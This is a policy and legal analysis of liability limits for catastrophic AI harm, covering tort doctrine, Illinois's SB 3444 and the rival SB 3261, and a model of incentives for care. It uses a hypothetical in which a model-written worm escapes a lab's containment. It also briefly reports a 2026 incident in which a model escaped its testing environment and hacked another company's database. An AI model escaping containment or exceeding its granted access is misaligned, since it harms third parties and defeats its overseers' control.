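# Liability limits for catastrophic AI harm: incentives for care, innovation and disclosure

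## How liability works and what a limit removes

A liability limit is any rule that reduces what an injured person can recover in court. Lawmakers have written such rules for many industries, and some now propose them for AI developers. These proposals would protect developers in advance from lawsuits over mass death or billion-dollar damage, usually on condition that they publish documents about their safety practices. Supporters expect this to encourage disclosure and innovation, while opponents think it would remove a main reason to be careful and leave victims uncompensated.

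The limits discussed here concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and catastrophic harm. Most statutes identify frontier developers by the amount of computation used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Catastrophic harm is harm above a level that the statute sets, commonly death or serious injury to 50 or 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. How much a limit takes from victims depends on what they could have claimed without it, so this section begins with ordinary liability law.

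### What an injured person has to prove

Tort law ordinarily governs liability for AI harm. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* defines a tort as a civil wrong, as opposed to a crime, for which the victim can sue for damages. Courts developed tort law over centuries, and each American state has its own version. Legislatures can change it, but it can apply to a new technology without a new statute.

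Most accident claims rest on negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that tests a new model by having it write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm exploits a weakness in the company's containment, escapes, and damages property on millions of computers worldwide. A victim who sues (the plaintiff) must prove four things against the company (the defendant).

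The company must have owed the victim a duty of care. This is usually easy to show for physical injury and property damage, because everyone owes strangers as well as customers a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause such harm. The company must also have breached that duty by taking less care than was reasonable. The AI policy group Fathom explains that liability arises only when the risk-taking was objectively unreasonable, so a plaintiff who shows only that the worm test was dangerous has not shown that it was negligent.

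The third element, causation, has two parts. The breach must have in fact led to the injury, meaning that proper containment would have prevented it. The breach must also be what lawyers call a proximate cause, which mostly means that this kind of harm was foreseeable. The fourth element is damage of a kind that the law compensates. A plaintiff must prove all four elements to win.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes whether or not it breached a duty of care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the textbook examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger, and who must pay for any resulting injuries even after taking reasonable precautions. The law reserves strict liability for uncommon activities that carry large risks even when done carefully.

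Recklessness is conscious disregard of a serious risk. It is more blameworthy than negligence and harder to prove, because the plaintiff has to show that the defendant knew of the risk. The engineers in the worm case were negligent if they overlooked a hole in their containment that a reasonable team would have found, and reckless if they knew about the hole and ran the test anyway. Under strict liability, they would be liable because the worm came out of their laboratory, whether or not they knew about the hole or should have found it.

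The degree of fault also affects how much a defendant owes. Compensatory damages aim to put victims in the position they would have been in without the accident, so they depend on the size of the loss. Punitive damages are added to punish and deter. They require malicious or reckless conduct, as *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out, so a merely negligent developer does not face them, no matter how many people it has hurt.

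### Duties before the harm, and the four parts of accountability

Catastrophic-risk regulation sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents and submitting to an audit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties of this kind on frontier developers. A regulator can penalise a company for breaching one even if no accident follows, whereas a tort suit requires an injury and an injured person to bring it.

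Accountability requires a company to explain its conduct, pay for the harm, take punishment where it was at fault, and correct the practice that led to the accident. People who argue over liability limits often use the word for different parts of this. Opponents complain that a limit destroys accountability, and supporters reply that published safety plans increase it. Both can be right, because a limit can reduce what a company pays while the plans make it explain more of its conduct.

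Lawsuits can make a company pay the people it harmed. When a regulator fines a company, the money goes to the government, and the family of someone who died gets none of it unless a separate law creates a fund. Regulation is better than lawsuits at making developers explain and correct their practices, because a regulator can demand documents from every developer every year and order changes before an accident.

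Lawsuits can also help explain what went wrong and correct it. A plaintiff can use the court's powers to obtain internal documents, and a judge can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. But the explanation comes late and often never reaches the public because, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment. Lawsuits mostly correct behavior indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Punishment can come from regulators, who can impose fines; from prosecutors, who can bring charges in egregious cases; and from courts in tort suits, which can award punitive damages if the plaintiff proves more than negligence.

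A bill that gives up liability in return for published safety plans can lead companies to explain more about safety while paying less for the harm they cause. Such a trade would also disrupt the way regulation and liability reinforce each other. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that breaks a safety rule today risks a fine from the regulator and, if someone gets hurt, damages as well. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the threat of damages matters most where regulators would struggle to detect the violation.

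### One accident under each form of limit

Suppose the worm causes $5 billion of harm. The developer was negligent but not reckless, and its assets and insurance cover the whole sum. The example includes only bodily injury and property damage because negligence law compensates purely financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances. The table defines each form of limit and gives its effect on this accident.

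| Rule | What it means | Developer pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Ordinary liability for negligence | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Liability cap of $1 billion | A maximum on what a defendant has to pay for one accident | $1 billion | $1 billion, which leaves them $4 billion short |
| Immunity | A whole class of claims fails, whatever the harm | Nothing | Nothing |
| Certification as an affirmative defence | If the defendant proves that it held the certificate, the claim fails even where the plaintiff's case is otherwise complete | Nothing if it held the certificate, otherwise $5 billion | The same |
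| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court takes it as true that the developer was careful until the victims prove otherwise | $5 billion if the victims disprove it, otherwise nothing | The same |
| Audit admitted as evidence | The court weighs the audit together with everything else | $5 billion if the court still finds negligence, otherwise nothing | The same |
| State indemnity above $1 billion | The state promises to pay damages above that sum in the developer's place | $1 billion | $5 billion, of which taxpayers provide $4 billion |
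| Preemption | Federal law displaces state law, here including the state right to sue | Nothing, unless a federal right to sue exists | The same |

A safe harbour is protection from liability that a company earns by meeting stated conditions. It can take the form of an immunity, a defence, a presumption or a cap. For example, an AI bill that protects only developers who publish a safety plan creates a safe harbour. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online platforms from liability for content they host, is the usual example of broad protection without such conditions.

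A cap leaves ordinary liability in place for small accidents and weakens it more and more as accidents grow. A $1 billion cap changes nothing if an accident causes $900 million of harm. If the harm is $5 billion, the cap pays each victim 20 cents on the dollar, assuming they share the money in proportion to their losses, and if the harm is $50 billion, it pays them two cents.

Certificates, presumptions of care and audits all give a developer credit for good safety practice, but the court must decide a different question under each. Where a valid certificate is an affirmative defence, the court decides only whether the developer held one, so victims can prove beyond doubt that the containment was careless and still lose. Under a presumption of care, carelessness remains the issue, but the victims must overcome the presumption that the developer was careful.

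A plaintiff in a negligence case must already prove breach, so a presumption of care that can be overturned with ordinary proof changes little for victims. It disadvantages them more when the statute demands stronger proof than usual or bars doctrines that make breach easier to prove. One such doctrine is *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself when accidents of that sort do not normally happen to careful people. Presumptions can also favour victims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes proposals under which a court would presume an AI system defective or dangerous unless the developer showed otherwise.

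A statute that lets a developer show the jury a favourable audit hardly limits liability, because it does little more than restate existing law. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that compliance with regulation is, by default, only evidence of reasonable care.

Even a rule that doesn't decide a case changes what victims receive, because it affects how much the case settles for. If victims claiming $5 billion have an 80 per cent chance of winning at trial, their claim is worth about $4 billion in negotiation, leaving legal costs aside. If a presumption in the developer's favour lowers that chance to 40 per cent, the claim is worth about $2 billion, and the developer saves $2 billion without having to rely on the presumption in court.

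*State indemnity.* Unlike the other limits, an indemnity takes nothing from victims and puts the excess loss on taxpayers. It is listed here because the developer's own exposure still stops at $1 billion, as it would under the cap. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the term "charity hazard" for the distortion in which a company expects the government to rescue it and so treats its worst losses as smaller than they are. An indemnity turns that expectation into a legal promise. Tran also questions its fairness, asking what justifies spending public money on private technological risk when the technology does not clearly produce a public good, as vaccination does.

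The effect of preemption depends on the law's wording. If Congress displaced state safety statutes but left state tort law alone, the victims would still collect their $5 billion. Congress could also displace both and replace them with a federal claim. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers on principles borrowed from products liability. The zero in the table is for a law that removes state claims without replacing them.

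A related rule, evidentiary privilege, keeps a document or statement out of court but doesn't limit damages or protect the conduct described in it. If the developer's internal test reports are privileged, the victims in the worm case still have a right to $5 billion, but they must prove the carelessness with other evidence.

The result in this example depends on the assumption that the developer was only negligent. A limit can exclude reckless conduct, in which case a reckless developer is liable in full. The dispute in court would then shift from what the developer should have done to what its engineers knew, which is much harder for an outsider to establish.

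### What makes a limit pre-emptive

A liability limit is pre-emptive when the legislature grants it early. The term is unrelated to "preemption", which concerns which government's law applies. A limit on AI liability would be early in two ways. No catastrophic AI accident has happened, so nobody knows what kind of harm the protection would cover or who would suffer it. Courts have also not yet decided how existing law treats such an accident. Illinois's SB 3444, a bill that would have barred lawsuits over mass harm, was pre-emptive in both respects.

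The value of the trade depends heavily on how courts would probably rule, so the missing rulings make it hard to estimate. In the example of the $5 billion accident, if courts would have held the developer liable in nine cases out of ten, an immunity takes $4.5 billion in expected payment from the victims. If courts would have thrown out nine such suits in ten, it takes $500 million, and the developer gains mainly certainty and savings on lawyers' fees.

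### How current law would probably treat a catastrophic AI accident

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a RAND primer for readers without legal training, concludes that AI developers face considerable liability under existing law, particularly if they develop or release models without rigorous safety procedures. The general duty of reasonable care covers them by default, without new legislation. The primer also stresses that much remains uncertain, and the degree of uncertainty varies greatly with the kind of accident.

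Victims have their best chance of winning a negligence claim when the accident happens inside the laboratory, as with the worm. The developer's own staff ran the test on the developer's own machines, and no act by a customer or criminal came between the carelessness and the harm. In deciding whether a developer breached its duty of care, courts give great weight to industry custom. If most frontier developers run dangerous tests on isolated computers and this one did not, a court would typically regard that as strong evidence of negligence. The example is no longer far-fetched, because in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's database. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites the episode among the risks that tort law must now handle.

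Misuse is a much harder case. A developer might release a model with weak safeguards, and a terrorist might use it to make a pathogen. Most American courts today will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to do harm if that harm was reasonably foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey call foreseeability "a pliable concept" and think it could be argued either way here. Experts constantly discuss the misuse of AI and several leading developers guard against it, which suggests that they foresee it. But many of these risks are new and have never materialised. Some courts also decline to impose liability for misuse that everyone could foresee, as they have in some suits against gun manufacturers. The three authors would not be surprised if states split over AI as they have over guns.

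Victims have the weakest claims when the harm comes from a capability that nobody expected. In a statement hosted on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Mackenzie Arnold warned that courts may treat such harm as unforeseeable and decline to impose liability. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sees the same difficulty in systems that carry out long tasks on their own, since neither the developer nor the user can predict the exact steps. Other scholars, Yao reports, reply that a court can ask whether failures of that general class were foreseeable, and that they plainly are. This reply seems right, but Yao thinks it shows only that somebody owed a duty, not how to divide the blame among the parties.

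Victims of any type of accident will have trouble proving their claims in practice. Someone who loses money to a hacker may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. Even if the victim can identify the system, its workings are opaque, and the developer holds the evidence of what it did or failed to do. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs in the most egregious cases to find enough evidence to reach a jury, but he worries about the cost of finding it, which lowers the settlements they can get and may stop some of them from suing.

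Plaintiffs have two ways to avoid having to prove negligence, but neither is dependable. The first is for courts to classify frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity and apply strict liability, as they do to explosives. Courts would consider the size of the risk, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and its value to society. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this classification is conceivable but note that courts are reluctant to add activities to the category. Courts also rarely apply strict liability of this kind to a manufacturer after it has sold or released the dangerous object, so the theory fits the case of the escaped worm better than that of the terrorist using a released model.

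The other route is products liability, a set of special rules for injuries from defective goods, some of which impose strict liability. It applies only if an AI model counts as a product. When Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026, no state court had clearly resolved whether software does. Even if courts decided that AI models are products, gaps that matter for catastrophes would remain. Products liability attaches to things that a company sells or distributes, so it would probably not cover damage from a model that the developer is using internally or one stolen from the developer's servers.

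Court decisions since the RAND primer have moved a little in plaintiffs' favour. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a companion chatbot and a teenager's suicide. That ruling means only that the claims were good enough to go forward. In January 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so it will not produce a verdict or an appeal. Other suits are pending, including several against OpenAI over users' suicides and one over a killing. All of these cases concern harm to individuals, so rulings in them do not establish how courts should treat a catastrophe that kills thousands.

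The scale of a catastrophe could make it harder for victims to recover damages. Judges sometimes restrict liability they consider enormous or indeterminate, on the ground that it would be unfair or bad for society. Victims of a nationwide accident would also sue in many states under different rules, before juries that apply broad standards to unfamiliar technology. A large enough judgment can also bankrupt the company that owes it, a problem that no rule about fault can fix.

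California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading, as a defence in itself, that the system acted autonomously. The developer in the worm case could not escape a Californian suit just by arguing that the model acted autonomously. But Yao notes that AB 316 and SB 53 leave open how courts should divide responsibility once harm has occurred.

This suggests that an immunity would take the most from victims of careless testing and careless security, less from victims of misuse (with large differences between states), and the least from victims of a real surprise. That estimate deserves some caution, partly because so much of it comes from one scholar, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. He is the first-named author of the RAND primer, a co-author of the article with the worm, and the sole author of the 2026 article. He and Mark Geistfeld of New York University are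 also reporters for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, which the institute approved in October 2024 and which aims to draw principles for AI from existing tort doctrine. The institute's summaries of the law carry weight with American judges.

The law may also become more favourable to plaintiffs. Most scholars want a stricter standard than negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence but would have courts repair it. When a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for instance by doing what would be a crime if a person did it, he would let the jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. Courts could adopt such a rule only in cases that reach them, and a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. An immunity would end those cases before any judge had to decide what reasonable care means for a frontier developer.

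## The Illinois bill that would have barred lawsuits over mass harm

Illinois considered an immunity of this kind in 2026. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 on 4 February. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, describes it as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill is six pages long and never came to a vote. A few of its clauses would have granted immunity in exchange for published safety documents, and much of the dispute about the bill depends on what those clauses would have done.

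### What the bill would have barred

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) uses the term "critical harm" for catastrophic harm, defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights, that a frontier model "caused or materially enabled". The harm must also result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that involves no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it. Crimes that require only negligence count, as does helping someone else commit a crime.

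This definition leaves out some very large harms. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step to shut down a power grid, the developer would get no protection, because the attack would involve human intervention and none of the listed weapons. Victims could sue for negligence, as they can today. If an AI agent planned and carried out the same attack by itself, the developer could claim immunity. SB 3444 would have made carelessness irrelevant in some of the cases where Ramakrishnan would let juries infer it from the model's behaviour.

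Under Section 10(a), a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not intentionally or recklessly cause them and it published two documents. Claims for negligence and strict liability, including products liability, would therefore fail. The section makes no exception for lawsuits by the state, and the bill sets up no fund for the victims.

This immunity would have covered only developers, which the bill defines as people or organisations that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. PPC Land, a trade news site, cites a Wired report that the threshold would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. A hospital or bank that used one of their models could still have been sued. Victims who could not sue the developer would have had good reason to sue such a customer instead, even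 though it usually knows much less about the model's flaws than the developer does.

The first document, a safety and security protocol, must summarise the developer's tests, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, use of outside assessors, cybersecurity, monitoring after release, and how the developer decides that a model needs further assessment. The developer publishes the second, a transparency report, when it releases the model. This report summarises the test results and what the developer did about any risks it found.

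SB 3444 would not have required developers to publish either document. A developer that published neither would have paid no fine and stayed under ordinary liability law.

### Hard cases

A developer that followed its protocol until launch day and then stopped the monitoring the protocol describes would keep its immunity, because section 10(a) requires adherence only "prior to the release of the frontier model". The victims would have to prove recklessness. They might succeed if staff saw warnings of an attack and dismissed them, but their case would be much weaker if nobody saw the warnings because the company had let its monitoring lapse.

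The wording fits accidents before release even less well. If a worm escapes from a laboratory during testing, the developer has not yet released the model and so cannot have published a report at release. A court could decide that the developer had failed to meet the conditions and let the victims sue, but the developer could argue that no report was due yet. The bill does not settle the point, even though victims of such accidents otherwise have the best negligence claims.

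A developer could release a new model without publishing anything if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated. It would not have to announce that it was relying on this exemption or record its reasons. Because of the word "reasonably", victims could still try to show that a sensible developer would have expected the new model to be more dangerous. That would bring back much of the inquiry into reasonable care that the immunity was meant to avoid.

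To use the exemption, a developer would have to compare its new model with one it had evaluated. If it released a series of slightly stronger models without evaluating them, it would have to compare each with the last model it had evaluated, rather than with the one released just before. That earlier evaluation need not have led to a public report, because the exemption refers to how the developer evaluated the model and does not mention publication.

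The protocol could be very weak. A developer might write that it asks the model 50 questions about pathogens, that it counts a score above 95 per cent as dangerous, and that it may then consider more safeguards. This appears to satisfy section 15, which asks for a "high-level summary" of the tests and an "illustrative summary" of actions that the developer "may take". The developer must also state whether it will use outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use them. It could redact trade secrets and proprietary information without explaining what it had removed. A court could check that the protocol covered every required item, but the bill has no standard for judging whether the tests or safeguards were adequate.

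A weak protocol could still hurt the developer if it showed that managers knew of a danger. A company would look reckless if its tests found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen and it released the model with no safeguards. However, section 10(a) withholds immunity only from a developer that recklessly "caused" the harm, while the definition of critical harm also covers harm that a model "materially enabled". Because of this difference in wording, the company's lawyers could argue that a terrorist who used the model caused the deaths and that the company, however reckless, only enabled them. That argument might fail where the misuse was foreseeable.

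Under the bill's threshold, a developer could owe less for injuring more people. Suppose each victim of an accident has a claim worth $5 million. A negligent developer that seriously injures 99 people owes them $495 million. If it injures one more person in the same way, and meets the bill's other conditions, it owes nothing. In court, the developer would try to prove that it had seriously injured at least 100 people, while the victims would try to prove that it had injured fewer. A liability cap avoids this problem because the amount owed stops rising at the cap but doesn't fall.

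Counting the victims could be difficult too. If 90 people sue over a toxic release and another ten fall ill a year later, the bill has no rule on whether the first 90 lose their claims. It also doesn't limit the count to a single incident, so a developer could try to add together many separate harms by one model, such as thousands of frauds it committed on its own, until they reached $1 billion. Cutinello reports testimony that at least seven families had sued AI companies over children's suicides. None of those suits comes near the threshold alone, but without a single-incident limit, a defendant could try to combine such deaths once there were 100.

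### Other ways to qualify, and the bill's reach

Section 10(b) offers two other ways to qualify for the immunity. A developer that has produced a similar safety protocol can agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. It can instead sign an agreement that lets a US federal agency examine its models and release information about evaluations of models already on the market.

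Neither route requires good results. A developer that signed the EU code and then broke it would still have "agreed to be bound", so it could claim immunity in Illinois while European regulators pursued it for the breach. A developer with a federal agreement could release a model that had done badly in the government's tests. Victims could use those results as evidence of recklessness if the government had released them. A developer using the federal route would also have to certify to the state's attorney general that its agreement qualifies. A false certificate would violate the Act, but the Act sets no penalty.

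Section 10(b) also uses "produced" where section 10(a) uses "published", so a developer that had signed the EU code could argue that an unpublished protocol was enough. It could even argue that signing protected it despite its recklessness, because section 10(b) treats a developer that signs as having complied with all of subsection (a). A court would probably reject the second argument, because the natural reading is that signing replaces only the publication conditions, and the official synopsis supports that reading.

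Under section 25(b), a developer could have complied with the Illinois Act by following another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. If courts accepted California's SB 53 as similar enough, large frontier developers would have gained immunity in Illinois for doing what California already required. Illinois would have given up its residents' claims and received little or no new safety information in return.

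The immunity would probably not have blocked lawsuits by most victims of a nationwide accident. The bill contains no territorial limit, but a court in another state, such as Indiana, decides for itself which state's law applies, usually based on where the injury happened and where the parties are based. It would have little reason to apply an Illinois immunity when an Indiana victim sued a Californian company. Illinois has a little under 4 per cent of the country's population, so if a computer worm did $5 billion of damage spread evenly across the country, the bill could have barred less than $200 million of claims. Developers stood to gain more from the chance that other states or Congress would copy the bill.

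The bill could have been especially unfair to people in Illinois because its threshold counted victims wherever they lived. Two people hurt in Chicago could have lost their claims because 98 others were hurt elsewhere, even though those 98 might still have been able to sue at home.

Under section 25(a), the Act would also stop applying if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. The immunity would end with the rest of the Act, even if the federal rules covered only safety reports and not liability. A modest reporting rule from a federal agency might be enough. The section does not specify whether the immunity would still apply if a victim was injured before the federal rule took effect but sued afterwards.

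### The case for the bill

OpenAI defended SB 3444 mainly on grounds of access and national consistency. A spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology (quoted in Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The company told Fortune that it would keep working with states while there was no federal legislation, and that it hoped their laws would shape a national framework.

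At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 9 April, TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, made a related argument about state AI laws in general. According to Cutinello, TechNet adviser Jarrett Catlin warned that smaller companies would struggle to follow a patchwork of state laws. Catlin also said Illinois risked becoming a "compliance outlier" that some companies might leave.

The consistency argument has some force on paperwork. Describing the same tests in several formats for several governments does not improve safety, and SB 3444 would have accepted European, federal or other states' frameworks instead. Six months before Cunningham filed the bill, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had asked California's governor for similar treatment in a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025).

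A state can recognise other governments' frameworks without granting immunity. It can require a safety plan, accept the EU code as a substitute, and leave negligence law as it is. The immunity would have made US law less uniform, since victims of the same accident could still have sued in other states.

The argument about access is relevant to immunity because a developer that fears an enormous judgment might hold back a useful model. OpenAI asserted this benefit in its published statements but gave no example of a model that liability had kept off the market. A supporter could add that the bill would have taken little from victims of terrorism, whose claims against a developer are uncertain anyway. That is a fair point about the weapons half of the definition, but a weaker one about the other half, which includes cases in which a developer's own agent breaks into computers without any criminal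 directing it.

OpenAI also stood to benefit from the bill. It is among the companies most likely to be sued over a catastrophe, and the bill would have spared it from paying for one it caused through carelessness.

### The opponents and their rival bill

Anthropic, another frontier developer, opposed the bill in April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told Fortune that a transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the protection somewhat, since developers would still have been liable for recklessness and for harm below the threshold. But victims of a catastrophe would have lost their claims for negligence.

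The legal scholars Munis interviewed objected to the same feature. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. She was comparing the bill with strict liability, but its standard is also well below ordinary negligence. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a weak requirement. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, so he was already committed to the opposite policy.

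The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued for stronger safety rules at the April hearing. According to Cutinello, the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, cited the lawsuits over suicides, recent cyberattacks that used AI, and disclosures by at least three leading companies that their models might help novices build biological weapons. This evidence supports regulation more directly than it supports liability. But the disclosures do help the case against SB 3444, because the bill would remove negligence claims over a risk that the industry itself takes seriously.

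Wisor also told the senators that polling showed most people in Illinois supported AI regulation, especially to protect minors. This was an advocacy group's summary of public opinion, and it concerned regulation in general, so it doesn't show whether people thought a developer should pay for a catastrophe.

Anthropic and the Secure AI Project backed another bill, SB 3261, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed the day before SB 3444. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required safety plans from frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and barred them from using or deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The General Assembly's synopsis, *Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026), also lists audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties.

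| Feature | SB 3444 | SB 3261 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Optional, in return for immunity | Compulsory for large frontier developers |
| Standard for the plan | None | If successful, it would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk |
| Models in internal use | Not on the list of contents | The plan must cover their risks |
| Redactions | No explanation needed | The developer justifies them where it safely can and keeps the full text for five years |
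| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Outside review | The developer chooses | Third-party audits |
| Sanction | Loss of immunity | Civil penalties |

Munis reports that SB 3261 would also have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe distress. The state's synopsis mentions only civil penalties, which would not compensate the child's family. Even without a new right to sue, victims of a catastrophe could probably have used a breach of SB 3261 as evidence of negligence.

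Anthropic's position deserves the same suspicion as OpenAI's. Its objection to SB 3444 is more credible because it would have enjoyed the immunity too, but it may have given up little by objecting. Experts told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass, and opposing it let Anthropic distinguish itself from a rival with which it has a long-running feud over safety. SB 3261 would also have burdened Anthropic less than developers with weaker practices. According to the bill's findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers report consistently.

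Anthropic has not always welcomed legislation on catastrophic harm either. In 2024 it sought changes to California's SB 1047, which would have created liability for such harm. *Poll*, from AIPI, an advocacy group that favoured the bill, says the company lobbied against its passage, although the poll's title refers only to "proposed changes". In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, a press article on a California state senator's website, the policy analyst Dean Ball suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta could agree on a federal standard that shields developers from most liability. He was predicting what the industry might accept, and his remarks do not show that Anthropic has asked for such a shield.

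### OpenAI's reversal and the end of the bill

In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and offered a path toward national standards. The company had been "silent" on the safe harbour, she wrote, and some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

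This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. The safety protocol and the transparency report appear in SB 3444 only as conditions for immunity. Without the safe harbour, the bill would have given developers no reason to publish either one, so it contained no separate safety measure for OpenAI to support. Transformer also reports that Cunningham himself called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", which makes it unlikely that the company had overlooked the immunity clause. When reporters asked about the immunity in April, the company defended the bill's approach and did not disown that part of it.

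The quoted April statements partly fit Niedermeyer's account, since they include praise for transparency, risk reduction and access but no argument that victims of a careless developer should go unpaid. In Transformer's interpretation, OpenAI was backtracking, possibly because its public affairs chief was "simply reading the room". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, had by then called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process.

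The company acted on its new position by joining Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a successor to SB 3261 that requires outside audits. This was apparently the first time OpenAI had supported such audits in a state bill, according to Transformer. Cunningham made a similar shift. *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that he presented a package of eight AI bills on 13 May, and the Illinois Senate Democrats list SB 315 among them. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

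SB 3444 ended without the Senate having voted on the immunity at any stage. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), the official history of the bill, shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then on 22 May sent it back to the Assignments committee, which decides where bills go next.

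## The argument that limits weaken the incentive to take care

Most opponents of SB 3444 assumed that a developer would be less careful if nobody could sue it for negligence. A year earlier, the California Senate Judiciary Committee had made this argument explicitly in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), its analysis of a bill to protect certified AI systems from injury claims. The committee wrote that immunity "disincentivizes careful planning" because it relieves people of the responsibility to act with appropriate care.

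In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers can lower the risk of a catastrophe, at a cost.
2. Most of the harm would fall on outsiders, so developers bear little of it unless the law makes them pay.
3. What a developer expects to pay for accidents affects what it spends on preventing them.
4. A liability limit lowers what it expects to pay.
5. So a liability limit lowers what it spends on prevention.

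Hardly anyone disputes that developers can reduce the risk. In the worm case, running the test on isolated computers would have reduced it. It is far less clear how much a given precaution reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so the figures in the example below are invented. A limit lowers expected payments only if courts would otherwise have made the developer pay. Economists have tested whether expected payments affect spending on safety, with mixed results.

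### The accident model

The standard model has a company that spends x on care each year. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and each extra dollar achieves a little less than the one before. If L is what the company would have to pay after an accident, it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)L

Society also wants a low total, but it counts the whole harm, H, no matter who bears it. It wants to minimise

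x + p(x)H

The company stops spending on care when one more dollar would save it only a dollar in expected payments, or −p′(x)L = 1. The socially best level of spending is the point where one more dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x)H = 1. The company therefore spends the right amount if its payment L equals the harm H, and too little if L is smaller. As Trout notes, results of this kind assume that everyone is rational and perfectly informed and that the courts work as intended.

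Suppose an accident would do $20 billion of harm and has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. Moving its dangerous tests to an isolated computing cluster would cost the developer $50 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million, so the precaution is worth twice what it costs.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm, so the precaution saves it $100 million a year in expected payments, and it spends the $50 million. With a $4 billion cap, its expected payments are $40 million without the precaution and $20 million with it. Spending $50 million would save only $20 million, so the developer doesn't take the precaution. Any cap below $10 billion leads to the same decision.

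Under the cap, the developer would still buy an equally effective precaution that cost $15 million. But because the cap is a fifth of the harm, a precaution pays for itself only if it prevents at least five dollars of expected harm for every dollar spent.

A negligence rule gives the developer a stronger reason to take this particular precaution. Suppose a court would consider the isolated cluster part of reasonable care. A developer that pays for the cluster then owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, while one that skips it owes $20 billion after an accident, or $200 million a year in expectation. A $4 billion cap reduces that expected liability to $40 million a year, which is again less than the cluster costs. Under negligence, the cap has to be below $5 billion to change the decision, because the precaution removes all of the developer's expected liability rather than half of it.

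These figures are correct only if a careless developer pays for every accident it has. Half of those accidents would have happened even with the cluster, and a court might excuse the developer for them if it could identify them. If it did, skipping the precaution would cost $100 million without the cap and $20 million with it, and the decisions would stay the same.

| Liability rule | Expected payments the precaution saves each year | Does the developer spend $50 million? |
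|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | Yes |
| Strict liability with a $4 billion cap | $20 million | No |
| Negligence | $200 million | Yes |
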